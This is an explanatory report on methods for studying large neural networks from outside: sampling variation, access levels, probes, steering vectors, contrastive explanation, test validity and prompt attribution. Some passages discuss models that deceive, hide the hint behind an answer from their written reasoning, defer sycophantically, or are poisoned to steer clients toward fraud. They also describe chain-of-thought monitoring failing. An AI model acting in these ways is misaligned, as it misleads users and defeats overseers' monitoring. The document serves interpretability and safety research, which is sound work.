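# How to Investigate the Behaviour and Internal Decision-Making of Large Neural Networks from Outside

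## What an investigator can observe and change in a large neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, even the developer does not start with a description of how the finished network works. Researchers investigate this by experimenting on the trained network. They send it inputs, record the outputs, measure the numbers inside it, and alter some of them to try to work out what the network responds to and how it reaches its results. Most of this research now concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants.

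In external work, the investigator studies a finished network that somebody else made. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes building models that are interpretable by design from interpreting models that already exist, and this report covers only the latter. External work includes recording from the network's middle layers and changing values there, as well as studying its inputs and outputs.

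### From a prompt to an answer

A language model's tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every position in the text. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation.

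In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with the prompt "refund order please". In one attention step, the last position gives 30.9 percent of its weight to "refund", 44.0 percent to "order" and 25.1 percent to itself. After many such steps, the activation at the last position can reflect the whole prompt, including a remark several paragraphs earlier.

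From that last activation, *h*, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Token *i* has its own learned vector *w*ᵢ and a constant *b*ᵢ, and its score is *z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Hydari and Iqbal's example has four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give these probabilities, in rounded percentages:

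| Candidate | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Second token | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Third token | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Fourth token | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

A piece of software called the decoder then selects one token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next token. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. The same loop generates this reasoning token by token, and the reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model computes the answer.

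### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The random draw is the obvious cause of differences between runs. At temperature 1 in the table above, the decoder selects the second token about one time in five. Once one token differs, the context for every later token differs too, so two runs can diverge in the first sentence and end with different answers. An investigator who runs the model on her own machine can repeat the draws exactly by fixing the random number generator's seed.

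Temperature zero, which most software treats as greedy decoding, removes the random draw but not all variation. Computers round when they add, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in its last digit from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Commercial servers process many users' requests together, and the make-up of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore yield different tokens alone and in a batch when the two top scores nearly tie, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models and processors and found the effect negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the options of a hard multiple-choice question tend to lie. Providers also update models without notice, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) singles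 out as a problem for anyone who has only transcripts. Because one answer is weak evidence about a model, investigators usually run a prompt many times and compare frequencies.

### Why the weights do not explain an answer

Someone who has all of a model's weights can recompute any of its answers, apart from rounding differences, without knowing why the model gave it. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, therefore prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box". "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he says in Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*.

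A network's weights are the same for every prompt, but its activations vary. A full record of how the activations produced one answer would run to billions of multiplications. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue that an account of a model's answer has to be an abstraction that picks out the key factors, since an account of every influence would amount to a transcript of the computation. They add that nobody has settled which factors count as key.

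Single neurons, weights and attention units also often have no recognisable function, as Williams and colleagues note. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) searched two open models for weights that support deference to a user's false claims, and selected 1,000 in each, about one in ten million of those eligible. The researchers had complete access to the models, but they could not identify these weights from their values alone. They had to start from behaviour, collecting 512 examples of each model giving way to a user and then calculating which weights mattered to those responses.

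### The levels of access

Few investigators have full access to the network they study. The table lists the kinds of access they may have, from least to most, each with one question they can study with that access but not with the access in the row above.

| Access | A question it opens |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does a change to the prompt alter how often an answer appears? |
| Output probabilities | How far did the change push the model toward an answer that it almost never gives? |
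| Written reasoning | What steps stand between the question and the answer? |
| Activations, read | Does the network carry information that appears nowhere in its text? |
| Activations, changed | Does the answer depend on that information? |
| Weights and training data | How did the network come to respond in this way? |

Black-box access here means only the top row. White-box access means that the investigator can also read or change activations and weights. The rows are ordered for convenience, and real access arrangements don't always follow that order. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts raw reasoning as black-box access but puts output probabilities in an intermediate "grey-box" class, partly because outsiders can use them to infer a model's size and architecture. An evaluator may well see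 the reasoning but not the probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically excludes training data.

An investigator's access to a model limits what they can conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that trained the model can test whether poisoned training data caused this. The firm that deployed the assistant can search its logs for a planted instruction or a corrupted document, but cannot look inside the model. A regulator who has only the outputs must rely on substitute models and behavioural tests, and so reports with less confidence.

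### One answer, followed through the levels

A model might usually pick option B on a multiple-choice question but switch to C when an investigator adds the line "An expert indicates the answer is C" to the prompt.

An investigator who sees only outputs can run matched prompts, two inputs that differ only in the hint. Suppose the model answers C in 20 percent of runs without the hint and 60 percent with it. Bürger and colleagues measure the hint's effect with a formula from epidemiology, which here gives (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60, or two thirds. At least that share of the C answers given with the hint owe something to it, assuming the model would otherwise have reached C no more often than it does on the plain prompt. The comparison cannot identify which answers these are, so any single C may be one the model would have given anyway. It also does not measure the effect of hints she has not tried,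 and she cannot try them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count.

Output probabilities can show that a hint influenced the model even when its answer doesn't change. On an easier question, where the model answers at once, the hint might raise the probability of C from 0.0001 to 0.01. C would then be a hundred times more likely, but a hundred runs of each prompt could easily contain no C. Shapira and colleagues measure such changes in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which here rise from −9.2 to −4.6. Bürger and colleagues use probabilities to test whether the model needed its reasoning to reach an answer. They conclude that it did if the probability of giving that answer without any reasoning is below 0.01.

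The written reasoning may cite the expert, which gives the investigator a plausible explanation to test. It may instead argue for C on the merits and leave the hint out. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that hints shift answers even when the reasoning never mentions them, so the hint may still have influenced the answer. To find where C becomes likely, the investigator can cut the reasoning off after different sentences and let the model continue many times from each one.

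To go further she needs activations. Operators rarely save them, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, so in practice she must run the same prompt through the same version of the model again. The simplest instrument is a probe, a small predictor trained on labelled examples to infer some fact from an activation. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would switch to the hinted option, and these worked even on activations from before the first word of reasoning. She can therefore use a probe to judge one particular C, which she could not do with the matched prompts. Her judgement is still a prediction, because the probe's training labels came from matched prompts.

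A probe finds only what it was trained to find. Other tools start from features, which are directions or units in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept each, such as "someone has suggested an answer". Many researchers now think that networks store features in superposition, as nearly perpendicular directions spread over many neurons. If so, inspecting neurons one at a time will not reveal them.

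A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few of them. The investigator can use it to list the features that are active on the hinted prompt but not on the plain one. The list depends partly on the settings she chooses. Different settings can split one feature into several finer ones, and Williams and colleagues report no principled basis for preferring either version.

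An attribution graph is a diagram, computed for one prompt, that shows which features influenced other features and the output. For the hinted question, it might show a path from the word "expert", through a feature for suggested answers, to the token C. The graph leaves out anything the feature dictionary doesn't capture.

None of these readings shows whether information about the hint contributes to the answer, because it can be present in the activations without doing so. To find out, the investigator has to change something. She can copy activations from the plain run into the hinted run and see whether the answer returns to B. Or she can add a steering vector to the activations to push the model toward or away from a concept. A common way to make one is to run the model on many pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest and average the difference between their activations.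 The intervention replaces the activation *h* at one layer with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the vector and, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) explains, the coefficient *α* sets both the strength and the direction of the push. If a push away from "defer to the suggestion" changes the answer from C to B, and a random vector of the same size does not, she has evidence that the vector's direction matters to the answer.

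An investigator needs more than the finished model to find out where its habit of deferring to users came from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, along with most of the data. They found that deference was largely in place before the late stage in which a model learns from human preferences between answers, the stage many researchers had blamed. On every test, copies from the preceding stage, which trains on example conversations, already scored at least 92 percent as high as copies from after the preference stage. Even the training data may not reveal the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a preference dataset from which a model learned to give way under pushback, although the data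 held no obvious examples of it. The preferred responses expressed agreement slightly less often than the rejected ones, 5.93 percent against 6.41.

An investigator who controls training can also create a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test investigative methods on it. For example, the investigator could train a model to follow every hint and never mention it, then give the model to a colleague who has not been told about this habit. If the colleague's probes and graphs miss the habit, then failing to find it in an ordinary model with the same methods is only weak evidence that it is absent.

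## Choosing the question and the kind of explanation sought

An investigation often starts from a question like "why did it say that?". No experiment can settle this question as worded, because it doesn't include an alternative to compare the output with. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) illustrates the problem with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he said that banks are where the money is. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all.

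### Why this output rather than that one

Philosophers call a why-question contrastive if it names an alternative, which they call the foil. Khalifa, a philosopher of science, gives the example of Jane, who did well in chemistry. Jane may have done better than John because she worked harder, but that would not explain why she did well in chemistry rather than biology if she worked equally hard at both.

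*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must identify a causal difference between the two. Asking this kind of question makes a network much easier to study, because investigators can ignore anything that contributes equally to both outcomes. For example, a model's ability to read English helps it answer C on a multiple-choice question, but it would have helped just as much with B, so it doesn't explain why the model chose C rather than B.

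Suppose again that a model answers C after reading "An expert indicates the answer is C". The question "why did it answer C?" can be turned into at least three that an investigator can test:

| Question | Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Why C here, when the model usually answers B without the hint? | Run the prompt with and without the hint | A difference in how often C appears is the hint's effect |
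| Why C rather than D? | Change the hint so that it names D | If the model stays with C, something about C itself contributed |
| Why did it follow the hint here but not on another question? | Compare many hinted questions, sorted by how sure the model was without the hint | If it switches mainly when unsure, its uncertainty is part of the answer |

All three answers may be true at once. The hint may have influenced the model, C may have been more plausible than D from the start, and the model may have been unsure.

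When a "why" question doesn't state its foil (the alternative to what happened that the questioner has in mind), people usually infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people fifteen short stories, each followed by a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?". One group chose the contrast they thought the questioner had in mind. Their choices correlated most strongly with another group's judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with judgements of what was likely to happen next (0.58). The researchers also gave the task to four language models. GPT-5.2's most frequent choice matched people's in ten of the fifteen stories, while the two smallest models matched in five and six. A model asked only "why" may therefore answer a different question from the one the investigator meant, so the investigator should state the foil.

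Models also give contrastive explanations of their own. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) describes a simple way to test them. Six open models chose among candidates with short profiles, and each named one it had ruled out. One model's stated reason for ruling out a film was that its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence about the death to that profile and asked again. In a control run, he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

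With three of the models and four options, adding the missing fact had more effect than adding the irrelevant sentence. When only one of the two additions made the model switch to the candidate it had rejected, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The difference was not significant with the other three models, or when the first three had six options. There was firmer evidence, with six options, that the same irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile the model had named than to one it had not mentioned, which has nothing to do with the stated reason. Without the control, Rastogi would have attributed the whole effect to the stated reason, when part of it comes from making any edit to that profile.

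### Levels of explanation

A precise question can still have several correct answers, because people explain information-processing systems at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to reach its solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical form.

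The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a related distinction between three stances an observer can take to predict a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, the observer predicts from what the system is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes it does what it was built to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, she treats it as having beliefs and desires and expects it to act rationally on them, as a player does when facing a chess computer. The intentional stance makes prediction easy when its assumptions hold, but there is a separate dispute about whether that success makes the beliefs real.

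*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models. In one of its examples, GPT-4 (2023) counted the letters in a list with 97 percent accuracy when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent when it was 29. Suppose GPT-4 is given 29 letters and answers 30. The table gives six answers to the question "why 30 rather than 29?". The algorithmic and implementation answers are invented for illustration.

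| Level or stance | Why 30 rather than 29? |
|---|---|
| Marr: computational | Training fitted the model to predict text, where "30" is more common than "29" |
| Marr: algorithmic | The model estimates the length of the list and settles on a common number nearby |
| Marr: implementation | Certain attention units carry the estimate, and certain weights then raise the score of "30" |
| Dennett: intentional | The model wants to give the right count and believes that there are 30 letters |
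| Dennett: design | A system built to continue text plausibly is doing so |
| Dennett: physical | Electrical signals in the processors produced that output |

Most of these answers are compatible. The computational answer explains why the errors lean toward common numbers, but not how the model counts. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, several algorithms can achieve the same goal. But the answers can still conflict. If an investigator found that the model kept an exact tally and copied it straight to the output, the frequency of "30" in ordinary text could not explain the error.

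These explanations also differ in usefulness. The intentional one helps little here because it doesn't explain why the model would be wrong about 29 letters and right about 30. It is more useful in the case of the expert's hint. If the model answers C because it thinks the expert knows more, it should follow the hint less often when it comes from a small child, and an investigator can test that without examining the model's internals.

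Researchers disagree about where the boundaries between Marr's levels fall in a neural network. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that level for matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them. They think essentially everything at that level is already known and that the open questions are all at the two higher levels. A claim to have explained a model "at the implementation level" could therefore be about its neurons and circuits, or about its matrix multiplications and hardware.

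### What counts as a mechanism

Many researchers who study the insides of networks look for mechanisms. Williams and colleagues explain that, in the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce a phenomenon. In a network, the parts might be features that strengthen or suppress one another, and their organisation would be the pattern of which features feed into which. An investigator who understands the mechanism also knows what to change to alter the behaviour.

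Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that most methods for explaining AI systems do not show how a system works as a whole or how it will behave in new situations. One popular method fits a simple model around a single decision to show which parts of the input influenced it most. Another finds the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Each answers a narrow question, and they argue that even many such answers together would not explain the whole system or predict its behaviour in new situations.

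CLIP is a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights important parts of the image would pick out the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Other work found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, an investigator can predict that other labels will cause similar errors.

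Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, and cite work on curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which researchers generated images that excited each neuron as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections back to the input. They found that simple edge filters feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into detectors for full curves. To check that the neurons did not merely recognise certain curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different fills and colours. One of the researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same scheme, and this network responded much as the original did.

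This is strong evidence for one mechanism of about 50,000 parameters, but weaker evidence that researchers can explain a whole network, since the curve detectors are only one part of the first five layers of an image classifier. In response to worries about scale, Kästner and Crook argue that the same patterns recur within a network and that findings from one model may carry over to others. Researchers have since used attribution graphs to do this kind of tracing in language models, though only for one prompt at a time. Kästner and Crook also accept that the narrower methods remain useful. For example, researchers can test whether an expert's hint changes an answer without mapping the whole network.

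### A stricter definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions.

A model-level explanation covers the network and the probabilities it assigns to the next token. It leaves out the rest of the system, such as the decoder, any tools, and any other models involved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this is a limitation, because the system is what acts in the world. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong file, the fault may lie in how the software passed a result from one model to another.

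An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network rather than useful fictions. The explanation that a model has a politeness setting may predict the model's behaviour well, but it is ontic only if something in the network plays the role of that setting.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect. Correlations, general laws and statements of purpose do not qualify. By this standard, the computational answer about "30" is not mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not regard other kinds of explanation as useless, and this one is useful because it predicts which numbers the model will get wrong.

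A falsifiable explanation yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) puts it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to match the network's internal states, not only its outputs. Suppose an explanation *E* implies that the network should be in state *s*ᵢ at layer *i*, and the actual activation there is *x*ᵢ. They call *E* explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that *s*ᵢ is close to *x*ᵢ at every layer. For example, two programs can sort the same lists correctly by different procedures, and a description of one would not faithfully explain the other.

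They acknowledge that how close an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose, but they argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They observe that in biology, a part of one mechanism is often a smaller mechanism itself, and which level matters depends on the researcher's aim. An investigator can start without settling this dispute, but she has to state her purpose and the precision it requires.

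### Testing whether philosophy helps

Williams and colleagues claim that research on mechanisms needs philosophy, and they support this with three problems: how to divide networks into parts, what features are, and how to detect deception from a model's internals. Deception is the clearest test of that claim, because philosophers criticised particular experiments and later researchers changed their own experiments.

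In 2023 several researchers trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes did not generalise well, and argued that information in a network is not a belief unless the network uses it in a way that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the failures of generalisation, and altered activations to check that the outputs depended on the information.

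The episode is better evidence that philosophy is useful than that it is indispensable. Any careful experimenter might object to poor generalisation, but the requirement that a belief affect what the system does came from the philosophy of belief, and it called for a different kind of experiment. Still, this is one case, chosen by advocates of the thesis, and it cannot show that machine-learning researchers would have missed the point without help.

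On a standard philosophical definition, deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, and lying means asserting something one does not believe. Jokes, fiction and honest mistakes can all involve false statements without being lies. A test for deception would therefore have to distinguish intention from error, and it is controversial whether language models have intentions.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

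Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Nobody can check a deception score against a list of the times a model truly deceived someone. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows a remedy from economists who ask people how much they would pay for goods that have no market price. These economists cannot look up the true value either, so they check whether people's answers change when something relevant changes and stay the same when something irrelevant does. For example, people should value a larger good at least as highly as a smaller one it contains. The economists also check whether different measures of the same value agree.

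*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) shows why such checks are needed. It compares a model's performance on questions about a complete chain of links with its performance on questions of the same size about a broken chain. If the model does consistently better on one type, the paper takes the gap as a sign of a hidden objective and calls it "deceptive intention". But a habit of filling in missing links would also produce a gap. A second measure checks whether the model's answers within one problem are consistent. This is closer to the ordinary idea of deception, saying one thing while believing another, but inconsistent answers can also come from confusion. The name would be better supported by a score that rose when the model had something to gain from misleading the user, but not when the problem merely became harder.

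Role play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. MASK, a widely used benchmark of how readily models lie, places them in invented situations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that larger and newer models, when asked, generally rate most of these situations as unconvincing. If a model treats the prompt as fiction, its false statements may be no more deceptive than an actor's lines. The ratings do not prove that models treat the prompts this way, since a model might find a prompt implausible when asked about it but still have responded to it as real.

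"Planning" needs the same care. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when Anthropic's model Claude writes rhyming verse, it picks the word that will end a line and then writes the line to reach it. This is planning in the sense that the choice of a later word shapes the earlier ones. But "planning" can also mean comparing several courses of action or keeping to a goal when circumstances change, and the rhyming result is not evidence of either. Writing that "the model plans" may lead readers to assume these other abilities, so it is more precise to write that "the model selects the end word in advance".

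A measurement can also go wrong in the software that reads the models' answers. Rastogi found that in 17.1 percent of the responses he could check, his software had recorded the option the model had just rejected as its choice. If he had not corrected the error, he would have reported six significant effects instead of four.

### Competence and performance

A low score does not necessarily mean that a system lacks the ability being tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what a person actually does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without presupposing human knowledge. In their version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet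 that standard under ideal conditions.

The format of a test can affect whether a model passes it. To test grammar, an investigator can ask a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and have it reply with a number, or she can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The direct question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly as well as to track it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding formats lowered scores in four areas, including grammar and analogies, and lowered them most for small models with little training data. Similarly, Millière and Rathkopf note that the same reasoning model can fail a problem when allowed only a little written reasoning and solve it when allowed more.

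Not everyone accepts the distinction between competence and performance for machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports the linguist Roni Katzir's argument that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. The results on test formats count against the strong version of this view. But "ideal conditions" can be defined too generously. With enough hints, almost any system will give the right answer, so an investigator has to decide whether the hints removed an obstacle or supplied the ability.

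A dispute about analogies shows why the choice of question matters. Models did well on puzzles with strings of letters, but worse when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure arises in the same parts of the system that produce its successes or elsewhere. Test scores alone may not answer that question, because it is about mechanisms.

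The distinction also applies to good scores. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that high accuracy on a syntax test does not establish syntactic competence if shallow shortcuts could produce the same answers.

### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. His dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch, which looked like insight to anyone who had not watched the dog learn it by trial and error.

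Morgan's rule is useful for language models, which learn from human writing and can produce the language of intention whether or not they have intentions. It would favour a habit of filling in missing links over "deceptive intention", but only when both explanations fit the results. In a network, it is often unclear which explanation is simpler, because there is no agreed ranking of the procedures a network may learn, as there was for Morgan when he ranked trial and error below insight.

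Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of demanding more of machines than of people. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of this. One is to treat every failure as proof that an ability is missing, though we wouldn't conclude that about a nervous student. The other is to dismiss a successful method because it differs from the human one. If a model has learned a general procedure for addition, the fact that people add differently is no reason to deny that it can add. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not add in general, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) make the related argument, in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, that evaluating models on benchmarks designed for people can narrow the research itself.

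Unequal test conditions can also make models seem to lack an ability they have. In one comparison, people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

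## Finding out which inputs a model responds to

An investigator with a precise question can change the input and record the effect on the output. Suppose a model answers C more often when the prompt contains the line "An expert indicates the answer is C", and she suspects that the model defers to authority. Comparing its answers with and without that line can show that the line has an effect, but not that authority is the reason, because the line also names an option and makes the prompt longer.

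### Matched prompts

She can separate these possibilities by running four versions of the prompt.

| Line added to the question | What it shares with the expert's hint |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| "The exam contains thirty questions in total" | Length and position |
| "A passer-by indicates the answer is C" | Length, position and the option named |
| "An expert indicates the answer is C" | (the hint under test) |

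If the model answers C more often with the expert than with the passer-by, the difference estimates the effect of authority. If it answers C more often with the passer-by than with the line about the exam, naming C has an effect of its own. The line about the exam is a control edit, a change of the same size in the same place but without the suspected factor. Rastogi's irrelevant sentence about a rejected film served the same purpose.

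An investigator who changes one input has to keep everything else the same, including the model version, the temperature and the rest of the prompt. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with the same weights, task instruction and decoding settings throughout, and varied only the text they added. In one task, 40 simulated participants chose between a guaranteed 50 points and an even chance of *n* points or nothing, with *n* between 10 and 180. The gamble is worth more on average once *n* exceeds 100, so the value at which a participant starts to gamble indicates its attitude to risk. Raising the prize in steps like this lets an investigator measure the size of an effect, which a single yes-or-no question can't do.

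The added text gave the participants a persona, asked for step-by-step reasoning, supplied six worked examples, or combined the examples with the reasoning. This design suits Fan and colleagues' aim of comparing ways to steer a model. It would not show whether the content of the six examples mattered, because no condition adds six irrelevant examples for comparison.

Each version needs many runs. If the true chance of C is *p*, the share of C answers in *n* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose the model answers C in 60 of 100 runs with the expert and 50 of 100 with the passer-by. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so authority may have no effect. If 400 runs of each version gave the same percentages, the interval would be about 3 to 17 points.

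All those runs use one exam question, and the model may treat other questions differently. To learn about its general tendency, she needs many questions, each in both versions. For question *i* she calculates *d*ᵢ, the share of C answers with the expert minus the share with the passer-by. This paired comparison removes the variation that arises because some questions get far more C answers than others. If *m* questions give an average difference *d̄* with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the average is *s*/√*m*. With 64 questions, an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.32, the standard error is 0.04 and the interval is about 0.04 to 0.20. More runs of the same 64 questions might hardly narrow the interval, because much of the spread may come from real differences between questions.

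The wording of the hint matters too. Suppose "An expert indicates the answer is C" raises the share of C answers by 0.30, while three paraphrases ("According to a specialist, it's C", and so on) raise it by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Most of the average increase of about 0.11 comes from one phrase, perhaps because similar phrases often preceded correct answers in the training data. An investigator who tried only that phrase would report a large effect of authority, and one who reported only the average would suggest a moderate effect across all wordings. Investigators should therefore test several paraphrases and report the result for each as well as the average.

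She also has to count the tests she runs. If she tries twenty factors that have no effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, she has a 64 percent chance of at least one false discovery, assuming the tests are independent. The usual remedy is to explore on one set of questions and retest any apparent effect on a fresh set.

A successful experiment of this kind shows that a factor influences the output, even if the factor never appears in the model's written reasoning. It doesn't show the steps between the factor and the output.

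### Dividing responsibility among parts of a prompt

Several parts of a prompt often influence the answer at once. Attribution divides responsibility for an output among parts of the input or of the network. For example, a hypothetical prompt can contain two remarks. In part A, the user says she leans toward C, and in part B, an expert endorses C.

| Parts in the prompt | Chance of answer C |
|---|---|
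| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.20 |
| B only | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.90 |

Together the two parts raise the chance of C by 0.80. The simplest way to divide this increase between them is leave-one-out, which deletes one part from the full prompt and measures how far the chance falls. Deleting A lowers it from 0.90 to 0.50, so A gets 0.40. Deleting B lowers it from 0.90 to 0.20, so B gets 0.70. These sum to 1.10, more than the total increase of 0.80.

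The excess arises because the parts interact. A alone adds 0.10 and B alone adds 0.40, for a total of 0.50. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present. Deleting either part removes the 0.30, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members, avoid the double counting. The investigator imagines adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each part changes the result when it arrives. For part *i* out of *n* parts:

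*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other parts, including the empty set. *v*(*S*) is the chance of C when the prompt contains only the parts in *S*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. With two parts, there are two orders. A changes the chance by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. B changes the chance by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.70 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55.

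| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding each part alone | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Shapley | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Shapley values sum to the actual change because they split the interaction equally. Leave-one-out can also understate the total effect. If the chance of C were 0.10 with neither part and 0.90 with either or both, deleting one part would change nothing, so leave-one-out would give both parts zero, while Shapley would give each 0.40.

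The argument for Shapley values is that no other rule meets four conditions together: the shares sum to the total, parts that always contribute equally get equal shares, a part that never changes anything gets zero, and when two results are added together, so are the shares. These conditions are attractive for dividing money, but it is less clear that causal responsibility can be divided this way. If an effect requires two factors together, asking how much of it belongs to one of them is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Leave-one-out at least measures something the investigator can test directly, which is what happens when she deletes A from this prompt, whereas no single experiment gives the share of 0.25 as its result.

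The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in probabilities or log-odds. Suppose either of two hints alone raises the chance of C from 1 percent to 10 percent, which multiplies the odds by 11, and both together raise it to 55 percent, which multiplies the odds by 121. The hints seem to reinforce each other strongly when measured in probabilities, but there is no interaction in log-odds because their effects add up.

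Computing exact Shapley values takes many model runs. A prompt with *n* parts has 2ⁿ versions, so ten parts need 1,024 versions and twenty need over a million, and each version needs repeated runs if the investigator can't see probabilities. In practice, she estimates the values from a random sample of the orders.

### Gradient methods

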